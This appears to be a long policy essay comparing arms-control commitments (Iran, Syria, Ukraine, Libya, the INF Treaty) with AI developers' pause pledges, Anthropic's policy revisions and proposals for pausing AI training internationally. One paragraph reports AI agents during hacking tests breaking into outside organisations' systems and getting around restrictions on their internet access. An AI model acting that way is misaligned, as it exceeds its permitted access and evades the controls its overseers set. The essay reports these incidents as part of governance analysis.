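Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. As of mid-November 2026, inspectors still have no access to the damaged sites and cannot verify where the 440.9 kilograms are, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA estimates that the uranium would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. An Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war is over for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The head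 of the IAEA told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had identified no attempt to repair the damaged sites.

Bombing a plant also lengthens the time needed to rebuild it, perhaps by more than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did. But the June 2025 strikes ended inspectors' almost daily visits to Iranian facilities. Nobody outside Iran can now say how long it would take to detect a breach, or how much work the missing uranium would save.

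### Chemical weapons and hidden stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. In July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile (OPCW, 2023). By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,300 tonnes. The convention had 193 members at the time, and four countries had not joined.

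A declared stockpile may not be the whole stockpile. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a chemical attack killed civilians near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW (2026) reports that all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 were destroyed. But in 2017 the Syrian government attacked Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Arms Control Today).

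Rebels overthrew that government in 2024, and its successor opened the country to inspectors. In June 2026, UN Geneva (2026) announced that they had found undeclared munitions and extensive documents. Syria has since declared another production facility and two storage sites, and in August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs under inspection, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The bombs probably contained no chemicals, since ThePrint describes the munitions that inspectors dealt with that month as unfilled. The search is far from over, since United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* mentions more than 100 suspected sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared.

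A state with a hidden stock has no need to rebuild, so watching the destruction of every declared tonne does not establish how soon it could use the weapon again. Inspectors suspected from 2014 onwards that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but their suspicions did not lead to an effective response, and the United States launched air strikes only after Syria had used the weapons. The 2014 operation was still valuable because it removed 1,300 tonnes that the government could otherwise have used in the civil war.

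### Ukraine and Libya

Under the INF Treaty, each superpower destroyed missiles in return for the other doing the same. Ukraine and Libya instead gave up weapons or weapons programmes in exchange for promises, money and better relations.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. By May 1992 the short-range weapons had gone to Russia, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. Ukraine agreed to give these up, and in December 1994 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. It received American money for dismantling, fuel for its nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. The Carnegie Endowment's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* (2024)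 states that Vladimir Putin has broken the security commitments twice, by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

Whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent is disputed. Moscow held the launch codes, as King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained on Ukrainian soil?* explains. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises the historian Mariana Budjeryn's view that Ukraine also lacked the nuclear fuel cycle needed to sustain an independent programme. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken full control within 12 to 18 months. The Kyiv Independent reports a 1990s estimate that Ukraine would have needed five to seven years to restore its nuclear potential.

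These estimates are compatible, because taking over existing warheads is a smaller task than making and replacing them. But even by the shortest estimate, Ukraine in 1994 had only an option to acquire a usable deterrent. To exercise it, Ukraine would have had to work on the codes for at least a year, during which Russia could have attacked or cut off its energy and the United States could have isolated it. Ukrainian leaders also did not value the arsenal mainly for deterrence. Sinovets and Budjeryn searched archives and interviewed participants, and found that thinking about the arsenal as a deterrent was conspicuously rare.

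The option was still worth something, and Ukraine gave it up on poor terms. Russia could break its assurance in a day, and Ukraine could not quickly get the warheads back. The money was easier to secure because a donor can pay in instalments as the warheads leave, while a promise not to invade cannot be delivered in stages. We cannot know whether Russia would have attacked a Ukraine that had spent those months and survived the pressure.

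Libya had even less capability to give up, since it had no nuclear weapon and was probably years from one. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British teams removed centrifuge parts, uranium compounds and a weapon design. In return the United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations, and Libya kept those benefits for several years. But nobody promised to protect Gaddafi's government. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed him, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. A disarmament bargain that ends badly for one state can therefore make later bargains harder to reach.

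### When inspection exposes the inspected side

Arms control would save both sides the cost of weapons that cancel out, and a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors look. But Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors see more than the banned weapons. Inspectors may learn where a base is vulnerable or how a leader's guards work, and the inspecting side could use that in an attack.

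In their model, one state might arm and the other can watch it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one short period, and τ the chance that the other side catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let k be the cost of the effort, and G what the new weapon would gain the cheater over being punished. The deal saves the two sides S in total, which is the most that the inspecting side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out discounting between periods, the state will not cheat if

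[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, which includes the chance of finishing a weapon because a finished weapon also becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, inspection must catch a rebuilding effort at least 44 per cent of the time. If the state first dismantles enough equipment to double the expected rebuild time, λ falls to 0.05. With the other values unchanged, the required chance of detection falls to 16 per cent.

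That reduction may decide whether a deal is possible. Suppose inspections that catch more than 30 per cent of efforts would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. The state will then refuse them. At λ = 0.1, no level of inspection catches enough efforts without revealing too much, but at λ = 0.05 a range of levels does. Physical destruction can therefore replace some of the intrusive inspection that a promise alone would need.

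In the model, the rule that detection and response must be faster than rebuilding also has an exception. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection could be perfect and revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible even with a fast cheater and a slow response. The inspecting side would learn of a breach at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. Both sides would save money for as long as the deal held. Cheating might succeed, but the cheater would lose its reward and gain nothing it couldn't have gained by arming openly.

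Iraq is their clearest example of a deal that inspection made impossible. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to show that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that concealed the programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

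Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so countries could verify the limits well enough through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories, like AI chips today, could be switched from civilian to military use, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how depleted its military stores were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

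In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The negotiators eventually agreed to restrict access and put a sensor at a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both governments accepted the remaining risk.

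A weakness in this evidence is that it relies on governments' own judgements of the risk to explain their decisions. Soviet leaders who wanted a treaty for other reasons may have been more willing to dismiss their generals' fears of espionage. The evidence from Iraq is more convincing because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger in private.

Iran makes the same complaint today, accusing Israel and the United States of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, the Business Times reports. When the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings in the past 18 months, but this does not show that inspectors helped choose targets, since the main sites had been publicly known for years. A neutral inspectorate could in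 principle solve the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. Coe and Vaynman point out that the state must also believe its enemies can't penetrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

### Which weapons states agree to destroy

Governments choose what to negotiate about, so the capabilities that treaties cover are not a random sample of those that states might give up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, draws on the strategist Colin Gray to argue that hostile states will not limit anything they consider critical to their aims. It adds that Washington tends to overlook breaches to keep negotiations going. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile in 2023, and this fits the first claim because the American state broadcaster VOA called the stockpile obsolete.

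Rivals may keep competing even after a treaty removes modern weapons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes agreements meant to achieve disarmament or stability from those meant to gain an advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three aims at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government seeking an advantage tries to limit the kinds of weapons in which its opponent is stronger, while continuing to compete in other areas.

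The INF Treaty is the best evidence that states sometimes scrap weapons they still want. The Soviet Union gave up 654 SS-20s, mobile missiles it had begun deploying only about a decade earlier, and destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States did. But it kept longer-range missiles that could reach the same European cities, so it could still threaten Europe.

These cases are good evidence that inspectors can confirm the destruction of large, declared objects, but poor evidence of how often a state would destroy something it believed decisive and could not replace by other means. Failures are also harder to count than successes, because a government that would never accept inspection has little reason to begin talks, and when nobody proposes a treaty, there is no record of why.

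## AI developers' pledges to pause

AI developers have written policies that set out when they would stop. These are weaker commitments than the destruction of Soviet missiles, which American inspectors could watch. The best-known policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From 2023 it included a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Critics said the company had broken a promise, while its defenders replied that pausing alone would have given the lead to less careful rivals.

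### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

The first version, from September 2023, consisted of conditional rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

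Anthropic's pledge was still firmly worded in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without this language. The company now keeps two lists: measures it plans to take whatever others do, and measures it recommends to the whole industry. Its existing ASL-3 protections are on the first list. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, point out that a stricter security standard, meant to stop states from stealing a model, now appears only on the second.

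Anthropic also promised two new kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the policy describes as "not hard commitments". Such goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, though Anthropic set that goal itself and judged its own success.

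### When Anthropic says it would delay

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, still contains some pledges to delay that depend on what competitors do. The first three rows of the table summarise the appendix, and the last describes a case it leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
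| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | Nothing definite |

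The last situation is probably the most likely in a close race. For cases outside the policy's three scenarios, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. If everyone knew exactly how careful each developer was, the two rules might often lead to the same behaviour. They differ most when nobody knows, because only the old rule required strong safeguards in that case. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

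The second undertaking is also easy to escape, because it binds Anthropic only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor meets the standard. One careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five meet it is only 33 per cent.

If all developers adopted this clause, they could still all race, each pointing out that the others had not yet shown strong safeguards. This is possible because Anthropic's clause depends on what Anthropic can observe of other developers' conduct. The conditional commitments studied by Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on what the others have committed to do.

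The first two undertakings also apply only to "highly capable" models, a term the policy ties to the automation of research. Anthropic has repeatedly changed the threshold for automating AI research and development.

| Version | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
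| 3.1 (April 2026) | Be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or plausibly help to double the expected rate of progress |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

The first row gives the lower of that version's two thresholds. The higher one resembled the threshold in version 3.0, but crossing the lower one already required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

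Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the test harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic would expect one unit of progress a year without AI's help, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help was 1.4 units a year. Version 3.1 required 2 units a year, and version 3.4 requires 2.8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this change and a change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

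The changes may well be sincere attempts at a better measure, and Anthropic said in April that it was bringing the wording closer to its original intent. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects the threshold or merely suits the company when the same company writes the threshold, measures its models against it and stands to lose if they cross it.

Anthropic's safety framework can still have consequences. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the framework in November 2026, just before its shares began trading.

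### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that pausing alone would not solve a collective action problem. It says that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before facing the problem it describes.

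The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does not benefit from stopping alone. Anthropic also claims that its own pause would leave the world less safe. Whether that is true depends on how valuable its safety research is and how much its presence at the frontier makes others speed up. Anthropic profits from staying in the race, so its judgement on these points is weak evidence. However, Williams and Freund, who write for a separate organisation, agree that the collective action problem is real.

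A second argument is that severe consequences discourage a developer from admitting that its model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, and others at Anthropic came to hold this view. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its new model is dangerous enough to cross the threshold. If it says so, it must pause, and it loses 20. If it says nothing and the model does turn out to be that dangerous, it loses 50. It will speak up only if 50p is more than 20, so p must be above 40 per cent. If it only had to publish a report, and lost 2 by doing so, it would speak up whenever p was above 4 per cent.

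The lighter rule gives the public a much earlier warning, but it doesn't stop the model. Another remedy would keep the heavy consequence and let someone other than the developer decide when it applies. The policy recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

It also proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of biological weapons, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests cannot show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it had little evidence to persuade them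 with while it was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed. It also found that governments were slow to act and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help.

Karnofsky argues more generally against binding commitments. In Mowshowitz's critical summary, the argument is that developers know too little to choose commitments well, so they will regret some of them. This is the argument from option value, and Anthropic's experience with thresholds supports it. But Mowshowitz observes that anyone who would rather not be bound can say the same. The argument supports commitments with a penalty for leaving at least as well as it supports having no commitments.

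### What the reversal cost

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would. He also thinks it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly just before a release. But he objects that people relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes later agreements harder among developers and between developers and governments.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and says the company should never have published it, but he thinks that whoever breaks a promise should answer for it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic employees told Habryka more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic in an online discussion for saying that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause.

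Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy's text had always allowed changes. Hubinger replied that he had described where the policy's lines were and had not claimed they would never move. He added that the approach had depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which now looked unlikely. Karnofsky has said that his writing on conditional commitments generally discussed escape clauses, and that he has seen few specific examples of anyone relying on a particular promise.

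Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic gave the impression that it had made a binding pledge and failed to correct it. That seems fair, because a company that lets people treat a statement as binding gains from their trust, even if the statement's wording allows it to change course.

The effect of the lost trust depends on who held it. In the assurance game described earlier, a side holds back only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other will too. A rival whose estimate of Anthropic's chance of keeping its word fell from 70 to 60 per cent would therefore race, but one that had never put it above 30 per cent would behave as before. Some of the best-informed observers were already sceptical. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had never believed in it. Employees, recruits and supporters,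 whose good opinion a company also needs, probably lost the most trust.

The effect on other developers may be larger. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

They still came to see version 3.0 more favourably than they had at first. As they describe it, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use its escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic drop the pledge and explain why, though they say it could have bound itself in ways that required it to give up less, for example by fixing a minimum number of staff for its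 safety goals.

### Whether the pledge closed any option

The old pledge did fairly well on three parts of the test for a commitment. Competitors could read it, although they could not see Anthropic's unpublished test results. It came before they had settled their own policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also responded as Anthropic had hoped, publishing broadly similar frameworks within months. But publishing a framework requires a much smaller sacrifice than joining a pause, so their response is little evidence of whether they would have joined one.

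The pledge was reversible because Anthropic could rewrite it. Under version 3.1 of the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice, which most treaty exit clauses require. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version.

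A company can also meet a standard by narrowing it. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not require that protection, and this may be right. But a company that can revise its own rule just as the rule starts to constrain it has not given up the option the rule was meant to remove.

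The pledge did give Anthropic a reason not to go ahead, since breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic faced some of these consequences in 2026 when it withdrew the pledge. It evidently preferred them to keeping a promise that might later force it to stop. In the terms used for deterrence, the pledge tied Anthropic's hands, but the penalty was too small to keep the company from withdrawing the pledge.

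The pledge seems to have worked better inside the company. Anthropic credits the policy with making safeguards a condition of launching new models, and says that its systems for blocking dangerous content improved because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. Here the pledge restrained Anthropic itself, as the rope restrained Ulysses. It would have helped even if no competitor had read the policy, so it provides little evidence that a developer's pledge can restrain its rivals. In his second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz treats the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and advises readers to rely on it only as much as they would on any such plan.

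### Escape clauses and state laws

Even before 2026, Anthropic's policy made an exception for cases where a competitor was less careful. The 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

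In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

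The two clauses differ in timing. OpenAI's applies after a release, which anyone can see. Anthropic's could apply when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. That requires a forecast, and a company eager to go ahead may make the forecast that suits it. Both clauses impose obligations on a company that uses them, as escape clauses in trade agreements do, but no outside body checks that the AI companies have met them.

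If many developers have such clauses, one developer's use of its clause can also trigger another's. Suppose five developers hold to a high standard and a sixth releases a dangerous model. If one of the five responds by relaxing its safeguards, the other four can then cite two examples instead of one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender would slow this process if OpenAI kept it under pressure.

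State laws make it costlier to ignore a published policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish such frameworks.

A $1 million fine is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions, though a finding that it broke the law could do more harm. California also lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore discourages developers from quietly breaking their policies but lets them rewrite those policies. Anthropic addresses these duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law does not necessarily enforce what the Responsible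 Scaling Policy says about delay.

### Halts and pledges in 2026

After dropping its own pledge, Anthropic increasingly asked for rules that would bind everyone. In June 2026 it called for an option to slow or pause AI development. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

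In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

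Each company halted after finding a fault in its own systems, which it had reason to fix whatever its competitors did. No joint agreement required the halts. They are good evidence that a developer can stop for a few weeks while keeping every option open, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year while others caught up.

Amodei (2026) argued in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

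With evaluators inside a company, outsiders could learn of a breach in days instead of months, and restraint based on reciprocity depends on that speed. Evaluators could also give an independent opinion on whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would weaken the incentive to stay silent. They do not prevent the company from training a model. The matching pledges suggest that developers will reciprocate on a measure that exposes them to scrutiny without slowing them much.

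On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump in which they agreed to police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The clearest case of restraint came on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei said no particular safety problem had prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer's halts.

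Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The six-week pause is short, and its cost is unclear. Amodei wrote of costly delays, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected a short delay to cost little, or may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents. Either way, the delay is not yet strong evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss.

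Anthropic's measures do not bind the company. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said the delay might grow longer. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, including people who led work on capabilities. This reassignment is probably the slowest of the measures to reverse, but a manager can still move people back within weeks.

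| Step | Effect on the developer's options |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Attached a cost to going ahead |
| Undertakings on competitors in version 3.1 | Attach a cost to going ahead, but only in certain situations |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | Keeps an exit open and attaches a small cost to using it |
| California's SB 53 | Attaches a cost to breaking a published policy, but not to rewriting it |
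| Embedded evaluators | Make a breach easier to see |
| White House accord | Announces an intention |
| Halts and delays in 2026 | Use up time that the developer can't recover, but leave it free to resume |

None of these steps prevents a developer from training a more capable model. The halts come closest to burning money because a developer cannot get the lost weeks back, although the benefits of fixing its own systems may offset much of the loss.

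In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the November delay, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on choices made by developers and the societies that govern them. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Diario TI, his reason is that a single company that refused to restrain itself could endanger the public. Unlike the steps in the table, such a law could remove the option to proceed for every developer it covered while it remained in force.

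Amodei hopes that good examples will also spread without a law. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, which he believes makes those companies more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that the effects are usually good, but objects that by racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

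Amodei proposes a much longer waiting period if all the leading developers are bound by it. Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model can help to build later ones. Under his proposed law, all the leading developers would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days when a model was much more capable, with an exception for safety work. That is at least four times as long, as one would expect if fear of competitors were limiting what Anthropic does alone. The law would also forbid companies to train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei leaves those levels to a qualified agency, which would have the same difficulty measuring them that Anthropic did.

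## AI pauses between states

Amodei's proposed law would bind every leading developer in the United States, but American regulators can't stop a training run in China. Pausing in both countries would require an agreement between two governments that each fear falling behind. Proposals for such an agreement differ in which options each government would give up and how quickly it could get them back.

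### From a domestic pause to a treaty

The easiest companies for a government to pause are its own. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out four options for the United States, starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the ban by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group regards the ban as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Companies would keep their chips and staff, so the government could lift the ban in a day.

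A pause in one country can still achieve something while that country's lead lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Most of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. The six-month gap is close to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

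If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe in Gan's model is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 per cent, and a joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27 per cent. But a joint pause can last longer than one by the leader alone, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 per cent. These figures assume that one country's unrestrained development is 75 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, and that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's project. Without the second assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

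Milder domestic rules can backfire in this model. A cap on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader's AI models safer but raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader late in development, when AI models are most dangerous, and the unrestrained follower catches up.

In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

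The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a stricter treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime based on it. States would ban training above a set amount of computation, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track newly made chips. They would also restrict research that could undermine the limit, such as research into more capable methods or training across scattered machines. People could keep using existing models.

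MIRI's draft agreement would last until states can develop superintelligence safely. It does more to prevent a state from training AI in secret than from leaving openly, because a state that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips, already installed in large data centres. Advance notice of withdrawal would therefore give the other members little protection unless the departing state had to disable those chips before leaving.

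### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at American, British and Canadian institutions proposed using chip hardware to pause the training of frontier AI models. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. They also defended it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in an opinion article for Mint. States would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. States would retire the old chips as the new ones became available. The pause would last about ten years, or longer if training methods improved slowly.

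Such chips are possible because training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while inference only applies them. A designer can therefore restrict the operations that training needs. In one version, the manufacturer builds a single approved model, including its weights, into the circuits. Chips like this already exist, but buyers have little use for them while new models keep replacing old ones. A pause would remove that drawback. However, flaws in a model built into hardware are harder to correct because its weights can't be changed.

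The plan relies on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and the machines' mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. China has come closest to making everything at home, but according to Fithian it can build only the second-best type of machine and still needs foreign components. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of training chips.

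The hardwired pause would gradually remove the option to train, so it depends on inspection in its early years and later on the time needed to rebuild chip capacity. At first the old chips would still exist, and inspectors would have to register them and check that nobody was training on them. A government that left the pause in the first year could resume training almost at once. Once the old chips were gone, a government that left would first have to convert factories, produce new chips and install them. That would probably take more than a year, and rivals could see much of it happening.

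Its strength would also depend on how bad the new chips were at training. If an inference-only chip could still train at 1 per cent of the normal speed, ten million of them would do the training work of 100,000 ordinary chips. A cheater might also split up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is inference, so lawful chips could do it while a much smaller hidden stock of ordinary chips adjusted the weights. Chips that run only approved models would prevent this, because each adjustment produces a new, unapproved model.

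Holliday says that the plan applies when the United States and China each want to pause, as long as each can be confident that the other is pausing. This is an assurance game, and verification provides that confidence. A government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs might also sign, but it would then look for ways to cheat, so the agreement would have to make cheating slow. Holliday adds that the United States could pause alone for some time and might interest China in joining. This is also more likely to work if China has assurance game payoffs.

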